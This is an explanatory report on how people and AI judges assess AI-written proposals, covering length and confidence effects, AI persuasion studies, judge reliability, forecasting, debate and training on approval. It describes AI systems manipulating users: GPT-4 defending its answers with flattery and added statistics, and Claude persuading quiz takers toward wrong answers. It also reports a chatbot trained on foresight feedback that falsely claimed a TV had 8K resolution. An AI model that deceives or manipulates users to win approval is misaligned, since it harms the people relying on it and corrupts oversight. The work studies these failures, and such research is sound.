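People's ability to spot mistakes can be measured as the chance that they give a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. The score is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always rates right answers higher. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The long explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

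The models' explanations left out useful information about whether their answers were right. A model assigns an internal probability to its answer, which users don't normally see, and this probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read ordinary explanations reached only about 0.6. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the internal probability, such as "I am sure" with a high probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

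A confident tone can be useful evidence if a system is confident only when it is likely to be right. Researchers can check whether this is true for trivia by looking up the answers, but to check it for research proposals that take three months each, they would have to carry out many of the proposals.

Most participants also knew too little to answer the exam questions themselves. With GPT-3.5's help they scored 51%, almost the same as the model alone. A specialist would rely less on tone when reading about a familiar method, but nobody can look up whether a new method will work.

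### Telling judges that an AI wrote the plan

A label such as "written by AI" should be the easiest part of a plan's presentation to test, because researchers can show it to half of the judges and hide it from the rest without changing the text. Any difference in the scores then comes from what the judges believe about AI. Some may distrust it, while others may expect it to have drawn on more research than any person could read.

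Such a difference would not necessarily be prejudice, because a judge might reasonably rate an AI proposal lower if they knew how far scores for the Stanford AI ideas fell after researchers carried them out.

The experiments on length and confidence can't show how large the effect of an AI label is. For example, all of Steyvers's participants knew that a model had written the answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, cite a more relevant experiment by Havin and colleagues, in which a model discussed controversial topics in Hebrew and was as persuasive as human partners, even though people knew it was an AI. Knowing the source therefore may not protect people from persuasion. However, the experiment compared AI with human partners, and measuring the label's effect would require comparing the same text with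 and without the label.

Blind rating is a practical way to avoid this problem when the manager only wants to compare proposals, but it can't help her interpret scores from colleagues who already knew which ones came from AI.

### When good writing becomes cheap

Good writing can be a useful clue to good work even if it does nothing to improve the work. It only has to be harder to produce for people whose work is weak. Suppose half of the proposals a company receives are strong, and that 80% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones are well written. The chance that a well-written proposal is strong is then

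$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

If everybody starts writing with AI and the figures rise to 95% and 90%, the chance falls to 0.51, hardly better than picking a proposal at random. The proposals are easier to read, but the judge can learn less from how well they are written.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before peer review. To estimate which papers AI had helped to write, they compared the wording of the abstracts with human abstracts from before 2023 and with GPT-3.5's rewrites of those abstracts. They measured how complex the writing was with the Flesch reading-ease score:

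$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Long sentences and long words lower this score, so Kusumegi and co-authors reversed its sign to measure complexity. They then checked which papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference showed the same reversal. Scientists who took up AI posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar scientists who didn't, depending on the repository. Reviewers therefore had more to read just as the complexity of the writing stopped being a useful shortcut for judging papers.

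The ease of writing with AI explains why the clue would become useless, but not why it would reverse. Scientists with weaker results may leave more of the writing to AI. Or careful authors may edit AI text into plainer language, and heavy editing also makes AI help harder to detect. The study can't separate these explanations, because scientists chose whether and how to use AI.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI writing often disguises weak work. But they measured quality by publication and reviewers' scores, and reviewers scored the complex AI-assisted papers lower. If those papers were weak, the writing did not fool the reviewers on average. However, the reviewers could examine methods and results, while someone judging a proposal has no results to examine.

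Judging ideas by how well they were written was also unfair to scientists who write in a second language, since they can have excellent ideas and clumsy sentences. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, classified more than a million academic authors as native or non-native English speakers and found that AI had narrowed the gap between the two groups in the variety of words they used. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will now rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would disadvantage newcomers.

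Another response is to ask authors for something that AI has not made so easy to produce. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 meeting. The program committee (2026) writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

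A video can show that somebody understands a paper. If an AI system wrote the manager's proposal, nobody may understand it, and the closest she can get to such a video is to question the system.

### Questioning the system that wrote the plan

In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Many asked GPT-4 to explain or justify its suggestions, and some challenged its answers. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

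The 72 participants seem to come from a larger experiment described in an MIT Sloan article. In it, 244 junior BCG consultants had to choose among three brands of a fictional company and could use GPT-4 as they wished. Each wrote a memo to the chief executive, which was graded on whether it recommended the correct brand and how persuasive it was. The 72 were probably the consultants who tried to check GPT-4's output, which would be fewer than a third of the group. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the sample as 244, so readers may think that the findings about challenged answers are based on more people than they are.

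When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics and analysis to support it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that the consultants hadn't asked for much of this material and that its volume could overwhelm them. If they pressed further, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, but kept its conclusion. After still more questions, it used a wider range of tactics. The researchers sorted the tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal.

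| Kind of appeal | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Apologised for errors but treated them as minor, displayed its calculations, or suggested that the user had failed to supply data |
| Logic | Added comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported its original answer |
| Emotion | Agreed with the user's remarks, copied their wording and wrote as "we" |

The researchers call this *persuasion bombing*. Downes (2026) objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have a correct answer. Downes adds that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor, and that a model asked to validate its answer imitates what people do.

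The experimenters marked one brand as correct, but the company was fictional, so no commercial result could confirm their choice. Downes's point about defending an answer is stronger, because an analyst who is right should also be able to produce more evidence under questioning. A firm defence is therefore not necessarily manipulation.

To show that GPT-4's defence is misleading, researchers would have to compare how it defends right and wrong answers. If it defends both equally hard, a vigorous defence doesn't help the manager tell whether an answer is right. A model that conceded every objection wouldn't help her either. Researchers would also have to randomly assign some consultants to receive plainer replies, because a log of GPT-4's tactics doesn't show whether those tactics changed anyone's mind.

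### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues compared arguments for right and wrong answers. They recruited 1,242 people online, 888 of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was a slightly later version of the model than the one that wrote the Stanford ideas.

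For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for. The researchers warned quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

| How often quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for | Claude | Human persuader |
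|---|---|---|
| Partner argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Partner argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than human partners when arguing for both right and wrong answers, and its advantage was about three times as large for wrong answers. That may be partly because people already chose the right answer 85% of the time when a human partner argued for it, which left Claude less room to do better.

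Each question had only two answers, so anyone who rejected the wrong one chose the right one. Quiz takers were therefore correct about 54% of the time when Claude argued for the wrong answer, and about 65% of the time when a person did. Averaged over arguments for right and wrong answers, their accuracy was about 71% with Claude and 75% with a person. They did slightly worse with Claude, the more persuasive partner, because it argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

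Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they saw that the AI was unreliable. A manager would see this only when her first projects failed, months after she had approved them. The researchers also suspect that Claude was persuasive because it wrote with more conviction than people did, which is consistent with how confident wording affected Steyvers's participants.

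The quiz differed from the manager's task in important ways. The researchers told Claude to argue for wrong answers, an instruction nobody would give a system that writes proposals. They also banned quiz takers from searching the web, so people could not check what Claude told them.

Language models do not always persuade better than people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, which combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, describes earlier findings as inconsistent.

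More persuasive models can also be less accurate. The Decoder reports on a study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues that covered more than 91,000 conversations and nearly half a million factual claims. The claims averaged 77 out of 100 for accuracy, but the most persuasive models did much worse. When prompted to rely heavily on information, GPT-4o was accurate in only 62% of its statements. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one percentage point to their effect. If business and research proposals are similar, the manager should worry less about a system that learns her tastes than about a proposal with more facts than she has time to check.

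### What a judge can do

The manager could start by giving every proposal the same template, so that a missing budget or fallback plan is easy to see. Si and colleagues at Stanford gave all the proposals in their study the same template and style, and the AI ideas still scored higher on novelty than the human ones, so style probably doesn't explain the difference. Since no proposals were left unstandardized for comparison, we can't tell how much the template or the style changed the scores.

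Terwiesch and colleagues tested rewriting on its own and found that it had little effect. A model that tidies up a confused description may also hide confusion in the method itself, so someone should compare the two versions before the judges see the new one.

The best-tested remedy addresses the effect of length on ratings. Kornish and Jones sorted 248 cake-frosting ideas by length into eight groups of 31 and gave each rater one group. When other raters had seen a mixture of lengths, the correlation between length and rated creativity was 0.31. With the ideas grouped by length, it was 0.03. The grouped ratings were not necessarily more accurate, because some longer ideas may have been better, and grouping would also hide that difference.

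Kornish and Jones also recommend a minimum and a maximum length for submissions, but did not test this. The manager has only ten proposals, too few to sort into groups, so a length limit would be more practical. She could set a strict limit for the part that argues for the project and a looser one for the method and the budget, so that she doesn't lose the detail she needs.

Before the judges read the proposals, she could also have someone delete phrases that only express confidence. Steyvers's results suggest that this would reduce people's trust in weak answers, but also in strong ones. Nobody appears to have tested this on plans.

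The manager can check some of a proposal's claims today. She can test the claim that no existing method handles a certain kind of data by searching for one, and she can ask a supplier whether the equipment prices in the budget are right. Walsh reports that the BCG researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and asking the model for neutral answers instead of confident ones. Their study recorded what happened when people questioned GPT-4 inside the chat, so it tested neither recommendation.

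Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, tried a related check with small-business owners in Maryland. Their tool, BizChat, writes a business plan and shows each section beside the information the owner provided. This makes it easier to spot a wrong price or an invented product. Fourteen people attended three workshops, where they discussed their plans with one another and compared them using a paper list of criteria.

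This early trial did not measure whether the owners caught more errors, and a plan can match everything its owner said and still fail. One owner later showed a printed copy of her plan to two people, one of whom told her it was "official", while the other wanted to "bulk it up".

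## Using AI models as judges and critics of plans

The manager could ask an *AI judge*, a language model that scores or compares plans, to read the ten proposals before she does. The judge could estimate the scores experts would give, predict what would happen if her team carried out each proposal, or look for faults and leave the decision to her. Researchers compare the estimated scores with experts' actual scores, and the predictions with actual results. To test fault-finding, they have to check whether people judge plans better with the AI's help than without it.

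### Why matching experts is not enough

A model trained to imitate Judge 1 in the invented table of five plans would learn to favour long proposals and would rank the best plan last. A more accurate imitation would reproduce the judge's mistakes more closely.

When the imitation is imperfect, agreement with experts says even less about results. Suppose an AI judge's scores correlate at *a* with the experts' scores, and the experts' scores correlate at *b* with the results. The AI judge's own correlation with the results can then lie anywhere in the range

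$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

In the execution study by Si and colleagues, the first panel's effectiveness scores for AI ideas correlated at 0.17 with the second panel's. Even an AI judge whose scores correlated at 0.9 with the first panel's could correlate with the second panel's anywhere from −0.28 to 0.58. Equally, a judge that disagrees with experts may predict results better than they do.

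### How closely AI judges match scientists

Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate AI hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, and gave the same rating form to three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question. Deep Research, which searches for earlier work before it answers, came closest to the scientists' ratings. Asking a judge to answer as the particular scientist usually improved agreement a little, but not significantly for Deep Research.

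The AI judges gave most hypotheses a score slightly above the middle of the 1-to-9 scale. When the researchers encouraged them to use extreme scores, the standard deviation rose by only 0.33 points. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) describes the same pattern in six mostly newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. If a judge gives nearly every proposal a 6 or a 7, its scores do little to help a manager choose which two to fund.

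A correlation of 0.35 is better than it sounds, because scientists' ratings are noisy too. The Stanford novelty ratings had an estimated reliability of only about 0.415, so a second panel's ratings might have correlated with them at about that level. The AI judges that Yu and colleagues built with newer models came close, at 0.36 to 0.39. However, Yu and colleagues had used the same ratings while developing the judge that scored 0.39, which may have inflated its score.

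Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings. They started with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and showed it pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist. The model learned to give each hypothesis a score *s*, which it turns into a probability that the scientist prefers hypothesis *i* to hypothesis *j*:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

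Two hypotheses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of 0.8 raises the higher-scoring one's probability to 69%. Training raises the preferred hypothesis's score and lowers the other's. Bao and colleagues set the training to aim for a wider gap between the scores when the scientist's two ratings were further apart.

On new pairs of biology hypotheses, the reward model agreed with the scientist 69% of the time about which was more novel, 62% about which was more feasible, and 67% about which was more likely to be true. On novelty, the best existing reward model tested agreed with the scientist 49% of the time, and Deep Research 43%. Deep Research may have done worse than chance because it sometimes gave both hypotheses the same score and so picked neither.

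The researchers compare the 69% with the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but the comparison is rough because the reviewers scored finished papers as a whole. Nobody had tested the hypotheses, so the reward model could only learn scientists' preferences, including any preference for ideas like their own.

### Small changes in the instructions

An AI judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of the question. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, using submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The numbers here come from *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, a summary by Ai2, the research institute behind the work. The team chose 154 highly rated papers whose reviewers had praised their originality and 145 rejected papers whose reviewers had disputed it. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5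 for 154 new ideas, giving it only the name of a research area.

Six AI judges then compared ideas in pairs. In one version of the instructions, the researchers told the judges that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. In a second version, they left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. When GPT-5.4 compared human ideas with AI ones, leaving out the reviewers cut its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. The researchers counted ties as wrong, so some of these changes may have been from the right answer to a tie.

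When people had written both ideas in a pair, the same change lowered GPT-5.4's result by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21. GPT-5.4 therefore looked like the steadier judge on human ideas, but it was less steady when AI ideas were involved. A manager who tested judges on old human proposals could easily choose the wrong one for AI proposals.

Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every AI idea was less novel than the highly rated human idea beside it. A computer science professor who checked 30 pairs without knowing the source agreed each time, but most pairs remain unchecked. The instability doesn't depend on this assumption, because if two sets of instructions lead to opposite verdicts on the same pair, one verdict must be wrong.

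Giving the judges more to read did not reliably help. Five abstracts of related papers improved accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some judges. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after seeing a separate paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ones. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was given unlimited web search and scored 0.78 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89 with five abstracts, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost ten times as much.

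If the manager uses an AI judge, she could word the question in several ways, swap the order of the proposals, and treat any pair as undecided if the verdict changes. This would protect her from arbitrary answers, but the judge could still be consistently wrong.

### Matching ideas to later papers

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) describes the HindSight method, released in March 2026, which compares AI ratings with later events without paying anyone to carry out the ideas.

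1. Choose a cut-off date. Jiang chose June 2023.
2. Generate ideas using only papers from before that date. Llama 3.3, an open model, wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. It wrote 100 after reading earlier papers and the other 100 from the topic name alone.
3. Collect papers from after the date. Jiang gathered 27,589 that appeared between June 2023 and December 2025.
4. Find the 20 papers closest in meaning to each idea. A paper counts as a match if its similarity to the idea is at least 0.96 out of 1.
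5. Score the matching papers and give the idea the score of its best match, or zero if it has none.

The score of a paper *p* is

$$h(p) = 0.6\,c(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

where *c* is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *v* is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 if it didn't. Among the ideas that drew on earlier papers, the median score was 0.403. That almost certainly means a match with a conference paper that had few citations, since the conference alone contributes 0.4. For a typical idea, the method therefore mostly measures whether something similar reached a leading conference.

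Of the ideas written after reading earlier papers, 81% matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of the others. An AI judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups nearly the same average overall score, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Within the first group, its novelty ratings had a rank correlation of −0.29 with the HindSight scores, so the ideas it rated as more novel tended to have weaker matches. In the second group the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

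Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. One proposal for a game-theoretic approach to aligning several AI systems scored 8 out of 10 but matched nothing. Jiang considers it too broad to publish.

But an original idea may match nothing because nobody else thought of it. Jiang acknowledges that the method favours conformity and that 30 months may be too short for some ideas. The objection is especially serious for the correlation of −0.29. Most papers extend existing work, so a familiar idea will usually resemble more of them than an unfamiliar one, and even an accurate judge of novelty could produce a negative correlation.

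The judge, Qwen3-32B, dates from 2025, so its training data may also have included the later papers. It could then have rated an idea as less novel because somebody had since published it, which would lower the correlation. Llama's training data ran until December 2023, six months past the cut-off, so it may have included some of the papers Llama was supposed to anticipate. Jiang treats those six months as a safety margin, but a fair test needs models whose training data ends before the cut-off.

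A match also shows only that other researchers pursued something similar. HindSight doesn't measure whether a proposal will work, which is what the manager wants to know.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested prediction more directly. They gave language models pairs of methods from AI conference papers, without the results, and asked which method had done better on most of the paper's tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with known results and let it search for earlier papers. On 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one method from after the model's training data ended, training raised its accuracy from about 52% to 77%.

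Bao's and Wen's teams each trained a model to choose between two ideas. Bao's team used scientists' opinions as the correct answers, while Wen's used experimental results, so only Wen's model could learn where scientists' opinions are wrong.

The 52% score may understate the untrained model's ability. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so random guessing would score 25% rather than 50%.

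Twenty-five experts also judged 45 pairs about language models, with five voting on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The seven-pair margin is small, but the experts as a group did no better than chance. They often preferred the more mathematically complex method even when it worked worse, a mistake the trained system mostly avoided.

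The hardest test used unpublished ideas from the Stanford project, about half of them written by AI. Each of the 33 pairs compared a new idea with an existing method, and the system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be from about 47% to 78%. A forecaster could also score above 50% on such pairs by knowing how often new ideas fail, without being able to tell which ones will.

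Small models can also learn to predict which research method will work better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on results from public leaderboards. It picked the better method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a far stronger model without that training.

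The latest models predict some results well without any special training. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 269 AI-written changes to small machine learning programs and ran each one. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual results, or an R² (the squared correlation) of 0.49. R² was 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi K3, an open model.

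These conditions were easier than the manager's. The models saw the existing program, its current score and the exact change to the code, and every run took less than 15 minutes. The researchers had also asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, which widened the range of outcomes and probably made them easier to predict than if every change had been meant to improve the score. Even so, all five models underestimated large changes in the score, and Opus 5.5's R² ranged from 0.39 on identifying dog breeds to 0.94 on classifying abusive comments.

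Models seem to predict less well in the wider sciences. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to early 2026 for *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Given four options, GPT-5.4 chose the approach behind an advance 79% of the time. Asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

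Many of those yes-or-no questions depended on fine details, because the researchers produced the false versions by altering real findings. One pair of questions differed over whether a compound would also strengthen the pain relief from opioids. A model with near-chance accuracy on such questions may still be able to tell a promising project from a hopeless one. But a model can evidently give a plausible explanation of how something would work without being able to predict whether it will work.

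An AI judge would be more useful if it abstained when it was likely to be wrong. According to *SciPredict* (2026), human experts were right about 80% of the time on experiments they considered predictable and about 5% of the time on those they thought someone would have to run to learn the result. The models it tested could not identify which results they were likely to predict correctly.

### Forecasting contests

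AI systems have become very good at forecasting public events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025.

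Four of the professionals outscored every individual bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

A second contest had similar results. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up, noting that the firm has not seen AI models match its forecasters in client work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and admits that its sample is small, but it rightly points out that Metaculus's questions are short-term.

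In the spring 2026 contest, for instance, all 297 scored questions resolved between January and May, within months like the Kickstarter forecasts. The questions were also about what would happen in the world, while the manager needs to know what would happen if she funded a proposal.

### Critics and debate

People can often check a fault more easily than they can find it. One AI proposal in the execution study called for a dataset that did not exist. The manager might miss the problem, but if an AI critic pointed it out, she could confirm it with a quick search. The critic does not need to be trustworthy, as long as she can check its claims.

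Some faults are hard to check, and a critic can make a trivial or invented fault sound serious. *Debate*, proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, is meant to help. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. The hope is that a false answer will be harder to defend, because the opponent can point the judge to the weakest step in the argument for it.

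*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten unfamiliar scientific topics, including the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, for three turns each. The share of human judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among judges who instead questioned a single AI arguing for one side, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

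The rise is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the debate group began below 50% and random guessing would also have raised its accuracy. It began that low because the researchers deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and at those sizes the final nine-point difference between debate and the single AI could be due to chance. Human judges did better in groups, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted voting.

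Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Larger AI panels were no more accurate. When similar judges discussed their answers, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, whereas in diverse panels a minority judge was more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

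Debate can also provide the signal for training a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines a weak judge that sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument, then decides whether to reward the answer. It cites earlier research in which debate worked better than three other oversight games, though all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

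None of these debate tests covers a plan whose outcome was unknown. Carro and colleagues cite a finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and two AI systems debating a new research method may know no more than the manager about whether it will work. They could still usefully expose a missing comparison or an unrealistic budget, even if that didn't settle the question.

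Researchers have tested AI critics of research proposals mostly against expert opinion. Zhang and colleagues describe ScholarEval, a system that writes critiques of research ideas. Its developers checked how many of 1,076 expert-approved points the critiques covered, and asked 18 researchers how useful the critiques were. Because experts can also miss the reason a project will fail, neither test measures whether the critiques find it.

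A better test would use proposals that people have already carried out. In the execution study, the second panel noticed problems that the first panel did not. Researchers could give an AI critic the original proposals from that study, without the results, and count how many of those problems it finds. They would also have to count its false alarms, since a critic that objects to everything will find every real fault.

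### When the judge and the author share errors

When one AI system approves a proposal written by another, they may agree only because both learned the same mistake. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that AI judges consistently rated AI-written research questions as highly novel, but human experts disagreed. Many of the questions were narrow or stayed close to the paper they came from, and the AI judges often missed this unless the researchers asked about it explicitly.

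Bansal and colleagues tested whether models were too optimistic about their own ideas by comparing each model's forecasts with those of the other four. The difference was effectively zero, at 0.01 standard deviations. This comparison can detect favouritism but not errors that all five models share.

In one of the researchers' examples, three models from different companies all wrongly expected a change to make a dog-breed classifier worse. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra for a change that would do this, and it proposed a setting that keeps the classifier simpler. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, and Kimi K3 predicted a small fall. The score improved by 1.00 standard deviation. One example can't show how often this happens.

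Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company propose more similar ideas than models from different companies, and they suggest that companies' training methods and data have become alike. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore give the manager less protection than she expects.

Adding more judges does not solve the problem either. If every judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors correlate at $\rho$, the variance of the average of *n* judges' errors is

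$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If their errors are independent, ten judges reduce the typical error to 32% of a single judge's. If the errors correlate at 0.5, ten judges reduce it only to 74%, and adding more judges can't bring it below 71%.

To measure how strongly judges' errors correlate, researchers need to know how the proposals turn out. They could collect proposals from people and several AI models, ask human and AI judges to forecast how well each would do, and carry out a random selection. Subtracting the result from each forecast gives the judge's error. If AI judges share blind spots, their errors would correlate more strongly with one another than with people's errors, or they would overrate AI proposals more than human proposals. The researchers would have to repeat each experiment, because one unlucky result makes every forecast look too high. Bansal and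 colleagues ran each idea only once, so their published data would allow only a rough first check.

Researchers could also run a test that takes less work. They could plant faults in sound proposals, some common in AI-written work and some more typical of people, and see which ones an AI judge misses. This would suit any use of AI to check AI work, including safety research. The manager could try it on her own judge within a week, although it would cover only faults that people already know to look for.

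## Training an AI on approval given before the outcome

So far the manager's scores have only decided which proposals her team carries out. If she overrates long plans, she will sometimes fund a bad one. But if her company also uses her scores to train the system that writes the proposals, her mistake will affect every later proposal, because the system will learn to write long plans.

### How training magnifies a judge's error

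Because of regression to the mean, the plan with the highest score is usually not as good as it looks, and the overrating grows with the number of plans. Suppose a score is the plan's quality plus the judge's error, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. The expected error in the score of the best of *n* plans is

$$m_n \, \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

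where $m_n$ is how far the highest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve lies above the average, typically 1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for a thousand. If both standard deviations are one point, the judge overrates the winner of ten plans by about 1.1 points and the winner of a thousand by about 2.3.

In this example the winner's quality rises by the same amount, so a wider search still helps. Training can do more damage than choosing among existing plans because it changes what the model writes. If longer plans scored higher in one round, the model writes longer ones in the next, and soon the judge is scoring plans unlike any they have seen. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises experiments in which Gao and colleagues trained models against an imperfect reward model. As they trained harder, performance on a more reliable measure first rose and then fell.

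This can happen without the developers or the model intending it. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether they scored well because they were good or because the judge was wrong.

### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that much of the error arises because judges have to predict outcomes. Judges give *foresight feedback* when they approve an output based on the outcome they expect, and *hindsight feedback* when they approve it after seeing the real or simulated outcome.

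Their argument concerns a person who talks to an AI system and then acts on what they heard. Let *s* be the state of the world when the conversation ends, such as whether a television really has the feature the person needs, and let *z* be the person's state of mind. $EU(s, z)$ is the benefit the person can expect if they act in that state of mind in that world. In slightly simplified notation, the two values are

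$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

The foresight and hindsight values both average the same benefit, but over different beliefs about the world. The foresight value uses *b*, the person's own beliefs, which depend on *z* and therefore on what the AI told them. The AI can raise this value by making the person more optimistic, even if nothing else changes. The hindsight value uses *P*, the beliefs of a separate *world model*, a system that simulates what happens next.

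The person's state of mind still matters in the hindsight formula, because a misled customer buys the wrong television. But the false belief no longer makes the purchase look good. This works only if the world model doesn't receive the AI's claims, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's instructions.

### Buying a television

The researchers tested the argument with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot can see the details of three products, while the customer needs a particular feature and has to ask about it. The customer's *true utility* is −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product it is

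$$U = \frac{\text{lowest price of any suitable product}}{\text{price paid}}$$

In one example, the customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't listed. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate approval claimed that B had 8K resolution, so the customer chose B, a wrong purchase that scores −1.

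The incentive to lie is clearest when no product is suitable. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing, expecting 0 and getting 0. If it instead claims that the cheapest set is suitable, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true, the customer expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 but gets −1. Foresight feedback therefore scores the lie 0.8 points higher than the truth, while hindsight feedback scores it 1 point lower.

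### Satisfaction rose while utility fell

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models as chatbots, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). A larger model, Llama 3.1 (70 billion), played a customer who visited two stores and chose the one whose service they preferred. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for each task to train the chatbots.

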